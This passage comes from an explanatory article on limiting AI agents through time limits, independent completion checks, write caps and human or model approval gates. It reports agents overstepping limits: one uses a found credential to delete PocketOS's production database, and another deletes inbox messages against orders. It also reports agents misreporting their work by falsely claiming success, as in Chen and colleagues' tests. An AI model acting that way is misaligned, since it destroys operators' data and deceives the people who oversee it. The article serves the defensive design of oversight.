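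A task longer than one time limit can still finish if the stopped agent leaves a handoff note for the next run. In *Bounded Loops*, the harness reserves part of the time limit for the agent to write down what it did and what remains. If the limit is *W* seconds and the reserve is *r*, work stops at *W − r* and the note must be complete by *W*, so the run never exceeds the time the operator authorised. The harness records the run as halted whatever the note contains. A reserve that is too large takes time from the work, and the note can be wrong, like any other model output.

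### Letting an independent check decide

All the rules so far use a proxy for whether the task is done. Where possible, it is better to check the work itself. The basic loop lets the model end the run, which assumes that a model able to do the task can also recognise when the task is done.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on embodied agents, which in this case controlled a simulated body in a simulated house. The agent receives an instruction, such as to turn on a lamp, and a camera image at each step. It isn't told whether its actions succeeded, and it must end with a report on the state of the task. The researchers gave one score for reaching the goal and another for both reaching it and reporting correctly.

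Two of the 20 models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in almost the same share of 1,000 episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao went on to report correctly in 37.1% of episodes and InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it kept going, mostly walking around the house, until the step cap ended the run.

Other models made the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, gave a report the facts didn't support in 69.9% of episodes. Among the ten models studied in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, with only 1.3 points between its two scores. The problem may also be milder for agents that work with software, since a coding agent usually gets an error message or a test result after each action. Chen and colleagues gave the simulated agents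 similar feedback, telling them when something blocked their path or was out of reach. This helped the better reporters considerably, but InternVL's score for correct completion rose by only 1.5 points.

Liu and colleagues had some success with asking the model to check its own answers. In a more elaborate version of their system, the model checks a proposed answer against each condition in the question, then accepts it, continues or tries a different route. Removing this step lowered accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.7% to 15.4%. However, a model that has wrongly concluded it is finished may also wrongly approve its answer.

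Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore take the decision away from the model. Their loop has a worker (the agent), a completion check and a budget, and it runs as follows:

1. The worker attempts the task and may claim to have finished. The harness ignores the claim.
2. The check, which is usually ordinary code such as a test suite, examines the files the worker produced. It doesn't receive the worker's account of what it did, and the worker isn't allowed to change the check's code or reference data.
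3. If the check passes, the run ends as done. If it rejects the work, the worker tries again.
4. If the check itself can't run, for instance because its reference data is missing, the run ends with an error.
5. If the budget runs out first, the run ends as halted.

Under this design, an agent like InternVL would stop soon after reaching the goal, and one like Claude Sonnet 4 could not end the run by falsely claiming success. The difficulty is writing the check. A request like "improve this codebase" has no obvious test, and an easier check, such as whether the existing tests still pass, would pass even if the agent had changed nothing.

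Even checks for well-defined tasks can be too lenient. When the researchers examined their own catalogue of 69 ready-made loops, they found 47 checks that would pass if the thing they were supposed to examine was missing. An empty ledger balances, for example, so an agent could complete a bookkeeping task by deleting the books. They repaired these and then tried a subtler attack, removing the content from files while keeping the structure. The repaired checks accepted 14 of 60 such files, or 23%. One was a data-processing agreement with every required heading and no text under any of them. The checks rejected none of the 35 sound files in the same test. (The 23% is not an error rate for everyday use, because the researchers designed the files to expose this weakness.)

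Retries make a lenient check worse. If the check wrongly accepts a bad attempt with probability *α*, and the agent makes *m* bad attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

*1 − (1 − α)^m*

assuming that each attempt gives the check an independent chance to err. With *α* at 5%, a single attempt gets through 5% of the time, but ten attempts give a 40% chance. A high cap on attempts therefore costs more than money. It gives an agent that can't do the task more opportunities to produce something that merely passes.

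### Setting the fixed limit

Defenders of hard stops reply that none of these rules can guarantee on its own that a run ends. A rule that forces an answer before the limit still needs a limit, and a completion check can reject the work forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues agree, since their proof that a run must end rests on the declared budget, not on the check. This reply seems logically right to me, but defenders who make it concede a good deal to the critics.

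If the other rules catch most stuck runs early, the fixed limit can be set well above the length of a normal run, so that it rarely cuts off good work.

The limit's value still has to be based on measurement. Of the 69 loops in the *Bounded Loops* catalogue, 65 allowed ten attempts and 60 seconds in total, an average of six seconds per attempt if all ten were used. The researchers then timed 31 attempts, which they call turns, by real agents from four providers. Each attempt may contain many model calls. The median attempt took 48.3 seconds, three-quarters took 72.5 seconds or less, and the longest took 270.6 seconds.

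At least half of the attempts that Bhardwaj and colleagues timed took less than 60 seconds, so they overstate the problem when they conclude that no loop's limit could fit even one real attempt. But two attempts of median length take 97 seconds, so most runs would have had no chance of a second attempt. Nobody had noticed that the limits were too short because the tests used a demonstration program as the agent, which finished in 0.4 seconds, and the harness checked the limit only between attempts.

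Their new limit is 90 seconds for each permitted attempt, plus the reserve for a handoff note. Ten attempts now get 900 seconds instead of 60. The 90 seconds is the 75th percentile of attempt times, rounded up. They didn't use the maximum because it rose from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds between two rounds of measurement, while the 75th percentile was 72.5 both times. A limit based on the slowest attempt would also be so high that the cap of ten attempts would nearly always end the run first.

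A developer can set a limit for another agent in much the same way:

1. Run the agent on real tasks, with the model and tools it will use in production. Use a temporary limit equal to the most the operator is willing to lose on one run.
2. Group the runs by type of task. For each run, record the turns, time and cost, and whether the result was correct according to something other than the agent's own report.
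3. Keep any run that hit the temporary limit and record it as "at least this long". Dropping these runs removes the longest ones and makes the final limit too low.
4. Take a high percentile of the successful runs, such as the 95th, as a first candidate. This needs a fair amount of data. With 59 runs there is a 95% chance that the longest lies above the true 95th percentile, and with 31 the chance is about 80%.
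5. Work out what a run costs if it reaches the candidate limit, and multiply by the number of runs that could go wrong at once. If the operator can't afford the total, lower the limit or split the task into smaller ones.
6. Reserve part of the allowance for a handoff note, and place the first warning at a point that most good runs never reach.
7. Review the runs that the limit ends, and measure again whenever the model or the tools change.

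The operator may also want to know whether a higher limit would be worth paying for. Suppose a share *q* of runs reach the current limit *N*, and a share *s* of all runs would succeed if the limit rose to *M*. If a success is worth *v* and a run of *n* turns costs *c(n)*, the higher limit pays for itself when

*s·v > q·(c(M) − c(N))*

The right-hand side is the maximum cost of the change, because some runs will finish before *M*. With the cached prices from the first section, a 100-turn run costs $3.05 and a 200-turn run $10.09. If 3% of runs reach 100 turns, doubling the limit adds at most 21 cents to the average run. If a third of those runs would then succeed, the change is worth making if a success is worth more than about $21. This calculation includes only the price of the model. For an agent that makes writes, the right-hand side also needs an allowance for the damage it could do in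 the extra hundred turns.

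## Limiting the damage by capping writes

That allowance for damage is hard to work out from the number of turns. An agent that spends 200 turns searching the same folder costs its operator about $10 at the cached prices in the first section and leaves nothing to clean up. An agent that refunds the wrong customer can lose more than that in its first turn. Supporters of write caps therefore want developers to limit what an agent may change in one task, and to treat run length as a separate, usually smaller problem.

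A write cap also avoids having to distinguish a stuck agent from a slow one, which was the hardest problem in the previous section. If the task is to find and correct one wrong address, the agent needs one edit, whether it takes 5 turns or 300. The operator still needs a limit on turns or tokens, because refusing a write doesn't end the loop.

### What the cap counts

A cap can count calls, records, money or messages, and each choice leaves a gap.

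| Unit | Example of a cap | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 25 edits | One database command can change every row in a table |
| Records touched | 25 records | One record, such as a price, may affect thousands of orders |
| Money moved | $200 in refunds | Losses that aren't payments, such as a discount code that anyone can use |
| Messages sent | 10 emails | One email to a mailing list reaches thousands of people, unless the cap counts recipients |

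GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a separate per-run cap on each kind of write for agents that maintain software projects. By default, an agent may open one issue (a bug report or task), post one comment and close up to ten pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Most of the defaults count operations, but some limit size. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, an agent's pull request fails if it touches more than 100 files, and the error message gives the number of files and the name of the setting to raise.

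### Where the counter goes

The counter has to be at a point that every write passes through and where the size of each write is available. A harness can read the amount of a refund from the arguments of the tool call, but it can't work out how many rows a database command will change. The database can run the command provisionally, count the changed rows and cancel the whole command if there are too many.

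GitHub's design keeps write permission away from the agent altogether. As GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out, a run goes like this:

1. The agent, which can only read, calls a tool to request a write. The tool checks the format of the request and adds it to a file.
2. When the agent has finished, a separate job with permission to write reads the file and counts the requests of each type.
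3. If there are more requests of one type than its maximum, the job rejects all of them before it contacts GitHub.
4. Otherwise, the job cleans up the text, checks the targets and carries out the writes.

An agent that requests six issues under a cap of five creates none, whereas with a running counter it would create five and be refused the sixth. The agent also has no credential for making the writes another way. However, it can't react to the result of a write during the run. This is tolerable for opening issues, but an agent that charges a card usually needs to know whether the payment went through before it does anything else.

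A per-run cap also resets with each run, like the turn counters in the first section. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a second limit for this problem, which restricts how often one user can trigger an agent, for instance to five times an hour.

### Reserving a share before the write

Suppose a task has $200 left for refunds and five agents are working on it in parallel. If all five check the balance before any of them records a payment, each finds $200 and pays it out. The total is $1,000, even though each payment was within the cap when its agent checked.

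*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault with agents that shared a budget for model calls. Code that checked the balance and then spent, without a lock to make other agents wait, went over budget in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the sharing properly, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never went over in 30 runs each. Khan also links 11 incidents in a catalogue of budget overruns to the same fault. The test was of model spending, not writes, but the arithmetic is the same for refunds. A result of 30 out of 30 suggests that the set-up made the collision certain, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs in practice.

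The remedy is to reserve the allowance before the write:

1. The software works out the most that the write could use, such as $200.
2. In one step that no other agent can interrupt, it checks that *used + reserved + 200* is within the cap and, if so, adds 200 to the reserved total. Otherwise it refuses the write.
3. It sends the write.
4. If the write succeeds, the software moves the actual amount from reserved to used and releases the rest. If it is certain that the write never started, it releases the whole reservation.
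5. If the outcome is unclear, it counts the full $200 as used.

The last two steps follow *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents and meters their resource use. It distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check, which can reject a request that is too large but sets nothing aside. If the system crashes after a write but before it updates the total, it can't undo the write, so it keeps the reservation on record and settles it during recovery.

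Reserving the maximum can hold up other agents. If refunds average $40 but each agent reserves $200, a shared allowance of $600 lets only three agents proceed at once, though it would cover 15 average refunds. The problem is worse for model calls, because nobody knows the length of a reply in advance. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Writes are usually easier, since an agent about to refund $40 can reserve exactly $40.

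A developer can avoid the shared counter by dividing the allowance at the start, so that five agents with 25 edits between them get five each. Khan's library divides model budgets this way, and a program that uses the same slice twice won't compile. But one agent may run out of edits while another still has some left.

Research on such totals seems to be at an early stage. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and named limits on what permitted actions may add up to as one of the main unsolved problems. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps budgets across a session. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, which is not the case when five agents check the same balance at once.

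### Writing twice after a lost reply

Step 5 above covers a common problem, in which an agent requests a $40 refund, the payment service pays it, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The harness gets the same timeout it would get if the request had never reached the service, so it can't tell whether the customer has the money. If the agent retries, the customer may get $80, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. Zhou and Zhang list such retries among the difficulties of controlling agents.

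An idempotency key solves this where the service supports it. The key is a label that identifies one intended write, however many times the harness sends it:

1. The harness creates a key for the refund and saves it before sending anything.
2. It includes the key in the request. The service records the key together with the refund and its result.
3. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
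4. If the service already has that key on record, it returns the saved result and pays nothing. If the key is new to it, it makes the refund.

Every attempt at the same refund must use the same key. This is easy to get wrong with agents because the retry often comes from the model. After an error, the model may write a fresh tool call for the same refund, and if the harness creates a new key for every tool call, the retry will look like a new refund. A safer key combines the task, the order number and the type of write. With that key, however, a customer owed two separate refunds on one order would get only the first, unless the key also includes something like the item returned.

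A retry with the same key should also share the first attempt's reservation. Otherwise, under a cap of one refund, a first attempt with an unclear outcome would use up the allowance and the harness would block the retry. The customer would then get no refund if the first request had been lost.

Some services don't accept keys, so a developer may have to recognise repeats by their content. GitHub's tool can drop an issue if its title matches another issue's title exactly or differs by no more than a set number of characters. If that limit is one character, the tool would presumably treat "Server 1 is down" and "Server 2 is down" as duplicates.

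### The worst case in dollars

With a cap on each type of write, an operator can work out the largest loss before the run starts. If *cᵢ* is the cap on writes of type *i* and *lᵢ* is the largest loss that one such write can cause, the worst case is

*L = c₁·l₁ + c₂·l₂ + … + cₖ·lₖ*

Suppose a customer-service agent may edit up to 25 records and issue one refund per task. A wrong edit costs at most $40 to find and correct, and the payment service rejects any refund above $200. The worst case is 25 × $40 + 1 × $200 = $1,200, however many turns the agent runs.

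| Set-up | Worst combination of writes | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the caps | 25 edits, 1 refund | $1,200 |
| Five agents sharing the caps | 25 edits, 1 refund | $1,200 |
| Five agents, each with its own caps | 125 edits, 5 refunds | $6,000 |
| No write caps, 100 turns with one write each | 100 refunds | $20,000 |

An operator can also start from a loss limit and use the formula to set the caps. One who can afford to lose only $600 per task could keep the refund and cut the edits to ten.

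The $200 figure for loss per write is more reliable than the $40 one, because the payment service refuses larger refunds, while the $40 is an estimate that nothing enforces. If one of the 25 records holds the price of a popular product, a wrong edit could cost thousands before anyone noticed. The formula also assumes that losses add up, which is not always true. Ten wrong emails to one customer may lose the account, while ten to different customers would each be a small annoyance. A loss within the cap can still happen on every task. GitHub's specification acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content without exceeding any limit, and recommends monitoring for it.

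### One call at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, the car-rental software company mentioned earlier. It did so with a single call to Railway, the firm that hosted the database, so a cap of one deletion per task would not have stopped it.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send the deletion request from the command line. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete anything. Railway's system required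 no confirmation.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the agent made the call and that the token was on the user's machine and gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

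In the formula, the number of writes was one, and the loss per write was a company's entire live database. A limit on size, such as a maximum number of records or gigabytes deleted per task, would have blocked the call. Railway would have had to enforce that limit, because a counter in the harness would have recorded only one shell command. GitHub's approach of giving the agent no credential would also have failed once the agent found one on the disk.

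A limit on size still allows small writes that nobody can reverse, so these need their own rule. The simplest is a cap of zero unless a person approves the write, which the next section covers. The alternative is to make the write reversible, as Railway did within days. Railway now delays all deletions through its API by 48 hours, and it also delays the deletion of backups.

The deleted data was later restored, though early reports made the loss sound permanent. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. But Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim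 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and says the data was restored "apparently in full". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Techzine says that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, which fits Crane's first post but not these later statements.

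Crane is the only source for several details, including the nine seconds, the staging task, the token's original purpose and the effect on customers. He also published the agent's "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking, which deserves as little weight as the Replit agent's claim to have panicked. The two sides disagree about whether a token could be restricted. Crane says Railway offered no way to do so, while Abdelwahab says tokens for a single project or environment existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting. Both accounts include the facts that matter most for write caps: one call, a token with full access and immediate deletion.

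### Large jobs under a small cap

The main objection to write caps is that some jobs need many writes. Suppose an agent has to convert 10,000 product prices from dollars to euros. Under a cap of 25, it stops with 25 prices in euros and 9,975 in dollars, which is worse for the shop than converting all of them or none. The operator will be tempted to raise the cap to 10,000, but at $40 per wrong edit, the worst case is then $400,000, and the cap offers little protection.

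One solution is to stage the changes. The agent prepares all 10,000 new prices in a separate copy, and nothing in the shop changes until a person or a program applies the whole set at once. Railway has a similar feature for changes to a customer's servers, which shows the differences and lets the customer discard any of them before they take effect. Staging works well with write caps because the size of the job is known before any of it happens. A limit can then refuse the whole job, as GitHub's does with a pull request of more than 100 files, and the operator can raise the limit for that job alone. Staging doesn't help with writes that have no draft form, such as a payment to an outside supplier, and it does little good unless someone looks at the staged changes.

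Another way to limit the damage is to work in batches. The agent converts 25 prices, an independent check compares them with the exchange rate, and the agent receives an allowance for the next 25 only if they pass. If the check always catches a bad batch, the operator can lose at most one batch, or $1,000. If it has an 80% chance of catching each bad batch, an agent that gets everything wrong will complete 1.25 bad batches on average before it stops, for an average loss of $1,250. That average assumes that the chance of catching a bad batch doesn't depend on whether the check missed earlier ones. A check with the wrong exchange rate would pass all 400 batches, and the loss could reach $400,000 again. Batches also leave the shop with a mix of old and new prices while the job is running, so this approach works best when each record is useful by itself.

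The third reply is undo, which reduces the loss per write instead of the number of writes. If the software saves each old price before changing it, restoring one might cost $2 instead of $40, and the $1,000 that covered 25 edits would cover 500. But undo has a deadline, and Railway's 48 hours wouldn't help a small firm that didn't notice the mistake until after a holiday weekend. Restoring a price also doesn't recover money lost on orders placed at the wrong price. And the saved copies have to be out of the agent's reach, or the same mistake can remove both the original data and the copies.

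None of these options is built into an ordinary write tool. GitHub lets an agent make one write depend on the success of another, so that a comment announcing a change doesn't appear if the change failed, but according to its documentation this won't reverse writes that have already succeeded. A developer who wants a large job to either finish completely or change nothing has to build that in or use a service that offers it. For jobs that can't be staged or undone, such as sending 10,000 invoices, the best option is probably to work in batches with a check between them. The operator is then accepting roughly as much damage as the first batch could do.

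## Requiring approval before a write

A write cap limits how much an agent can change but doesn't check whether each change is right. Under a cap of one refund of up to $200 per task, an agent can still send $180 to a customer who asked for a replacement. An approval gate holds that refund until a person or a separate policy check has reviewed the exact amount and recipient. Supporters of gates argue that no counter can replace this review, because someone has to judge whether a permitted write is wise.

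A gate can also slow a runaway loop to the speed of the person reviewing it. If the run pauses for approval before every payment, an agent that keeps trying to pay the same invoice can't pay it twice unless somebody approves both payments. A reviewer who approved the first a minute ago will probably question the second.

### One approval from start to finish

OpenAI's Agents SDK has a gate built in. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how it works, using a tool that cancels customer orders:

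1. The developer marks the tool as needing approval, with one setting in its definition.
2. A customer asks to cancel order 123, and the model replies with a call to the tool that includes the order number.
3. The SDK doesn't execute the call. It records an interruption and returns control to the developer's application, along with the pending call and the saved state of the run.
4. The application shows the call to a reviewer. If the answer may take hours, the application can store the state and load it again later.
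5. The application records the decision, approve or reject, for each pending call.
6. The SDK resumes the same run from the saved state. It executes the call only if the reviewer approved it.

Resuming the same run matters because in a new run the model would write a new call, which might differ from the one the reviewer saw.

The sample code in OpenAI's documentation approves every pending call without asking anyone. That keeps the example short, but if a developer copies it unchanged, their agent's calls will also run without human review.

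### What a gate covers

Unlike an instruction to ask first, a gate in code doesn't rely on the model to comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text in the model's input, like Lemkin's instruction to make no changes "without explicit permission". With the SDK's gate, the function that cancels the order doesn't run until the application has recorded an approval, even if the model writes that the customer has already agreed.

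The gate covers only the tool the developer marked. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion from the command line, so a gate on a separate deletion tool would not have stopped it.

Checking every write is harder when several agents share a task. The SDK also offers guardrails, which automatically check an agent's input or output. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail only for the agent that gives the final answer. Suppose a customer writes "sort out my duplicate orders". The first agent's guardrail passes the request, and the agent hands it to a second agent, which decides to cancel four orders. Neither guardrail checks the cancellations before they happen. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that makes the change. The approval setting belongs to the tool, so it still works after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

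Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally go. A reviewer who looks only at the second agent's conversation would conclude that the user gave those instructions. Anthropic therefore checks the delegation while it is still clear that an agent made the choice.

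A check on a write also has to finish before the write runs. OpenAI lets developers run an input guardrail in parallel with the agent to save time, but the agent may then act before the check finishes.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Many approval prompts show a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

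AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a request include the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. tianpan.co's *Designing Approval Gates for Autonomous AI Agents* adds what will happen if the reviewer refuses. For the refund at the start of this section, a request might look like this:

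```
Action          Refund $180 to the card used for order 5512
Customer wrote  "The lamp arrived broken. Please send another."
Effect          Money leaves today and cannot be recalled
Already done    Replacement lamp ordered 3 minutes ago
Agent's reason  Customer reported a damaged item
If refused      Agent confirms the replacement and closes the case
```

A reviewer can see within seconds that the customer would get both a lamp and a refund. They could not spot the mistake from a prompt that showed only the tool's name, the order number and the amount.

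The agent's reason comes late in the approval request because it may mislead the person approving the write. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreaching actions when Anthropic's engineers also showed it the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Nobody seems to have tested whether such explanations also mislead people. Still, having ordinary software fill in the amount, recipient and history from its own records is safer than letting the agent describe them.

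Reviewers also need a way to say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that tools make this distinction, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. Without it, an agent whose deletion command is rejected may request slightly different deletions, and the reviewer has to refuse each one.

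### Which writes should wait

AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers by their impact and whether someone can reverse them. The examples in the table are for the customer-service agent from the previous section.

| Tier | Which actions | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent acts freely | Drafting a reply |
| Notify | Medium risk | The agent acts, and the operator is aware of it | Correcting an address |
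| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The action waits for a person | A refund above $50, or any deletion |

Write caps suit the middle tier, where nobody checks writes in advance. A cap limits how many writes can go wrong before someone reads the notifications.

AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, suggests a stricter baseline in which even low-risk writes need one reviewer. That could mean hundreds of prompts for an agent that edits records all day, and the same document warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", so the three-tier version seems more workable.

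Fixed rules can decide most of the time whether a write needs approval. A rule can use a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so a $20 refund goes through and a $180 one waits. AWS advises against relying for this decision on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request. The tianpan.co guide would let an agent skip approval when it is at least 85% confident in its action. That seems a poor idea for irreversible writes, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may be just as confident as one that has understood it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, simulated agents often reported success after making no progress.

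A rough calculation can settle borderline cases. Let *b* be the share of writes of some type that are bad, *L* the average loss from a bad one, *r* the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review, including the delay. Ignoring good writes that the reviewer wrongly refuses, the gate is worth having if

*b·r·L > c*

Suppose one write in 200 is bad and each review costs $1. If the reviewer catches 90% of the bad writes, the gate saves money when a bad write costs more than about $222. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $1,470.

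### Approving without reading

The main objection to gates is that people who are asked too often approve without reading. The 13.6%, which comes from an experiment, is central to that objection. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the median session of the coding agent GitHub Copilot made 13 tool calls, but one session in ten made more than 111. A gate on every call would prompt the user once for each.

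Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they receive. Anthropic first put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though the rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if those 97 were harmless. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see how many users notice it.

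Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and the task was only a study. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. I therefore doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but these biases would have to be very large for the true figure to be good.

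The results of Yan's experiment were less discouraging. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

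The prompts in this study described actions in plain language and were too few to exhaust anyone, yet participants approved about 40% of the overreach, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Of the 34 participants, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was away. A user might well want the call without having thought to ask for it.

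Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who reported none (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. These habits are self-reported, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

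Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's old and new versions side by side or line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without careful review. They may simply be more careful, but the result fits the view that reviewers do better with something concrete to check.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, 11,429 reviews in total. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months in the same projects.

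Yu and colleagues consider declining attention the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. I find the second possibility harder to dismiss than they do, because better code would also attract fewer comments. In the same study, the median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because reviewers had longer queues. An agent that had to wait that long for each approval would get little done.

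Many users respond by turning the gate off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to automatic approval, and Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Experience seems to make users more likely to approve everything automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users do so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have replaced approval with watching. Watching lets them stop a slow mistake, but not a deletion that takes a few seconds.

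### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox can remove most prompts by letting the agent work freely where it can do little harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. At that rate, a session with 111 tool calls would raise about 8 prompts.

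The tianpan.co guide suggests that a business agent handling 500 support tickets a day should need approval on perhaps 5. If a careful review takes two minutes, that is 10 minutes of work a day instead of nearly 17 hours. The guide also recommends reconsidering any gate where reviewers approve more than 98% of requests. This is sensible for writes where a mistake does little harm, but not for database deletions, where one refusal in a thousand could justify all the other reviews.

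Asking less often may not be enough. In a second version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. People spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than those who reviewed all 18. Eighteen prompts is a light load, so this doesn't tell us much about people who face a hundred.

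Another remedy is to request approval for many actions at once, as a plan or a staged set of changes. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections are probably requests for a different design rather than responses to something dangerous, but they suggest that people read plans. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

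Large batches are hard to read, though. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found it difficult to review large changes or ones that covered many files. For a batch of similar writes, the reviewer can check a random sample. If a share *b* of the writes are wrong, the chance that a sample of *m* contains at least one of them is about

*1 − (1 − b)^m*

If 1% of the 10,000 staged price changes from the previous section are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including an error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If only one price is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch an error the agent repeats, but a poor way to catch a single expensive mistake. The reviewer should also check the largest changes in the batch.

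Standing rules let a person decide in advance whether to allow a type of action. AWS accepts them for routine operations if each rule covers a specific command, type of argument or resource and someone can audit and revoke it. It advises against wildcard rules, which approve every future operation of a type. People often write rules that are much too broad. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users have created a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules allow any command that starts a program such as Python. A Python script can do almost anything, so such a rule removes the approval gate. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also wrote overly broad rules. One person's settings always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex in "yolo" mode.

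Rules also fail when they leave the decision to a prompt. In the third version of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked only 39.6% of the overreaching actions, the lowest share of the three groups. When a prompt appeared for an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this, and some of the group were recruited later without random assignment. Where participants had chosen "never", the rule blocked all 31 overreaching actions it covered.

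Salerno and colleagues add that software should not automatically turn repeated approvals into a rule, because a user who has clicked "yes" twenty times may be tired rather than convinced.

### A second model as reviewer

The most ambitious remedy gives most of the reviewing to another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first let through reads and edits to files inside the project. A classifier, here a language model that answers "allow" or "block", examines the rest in two stages:

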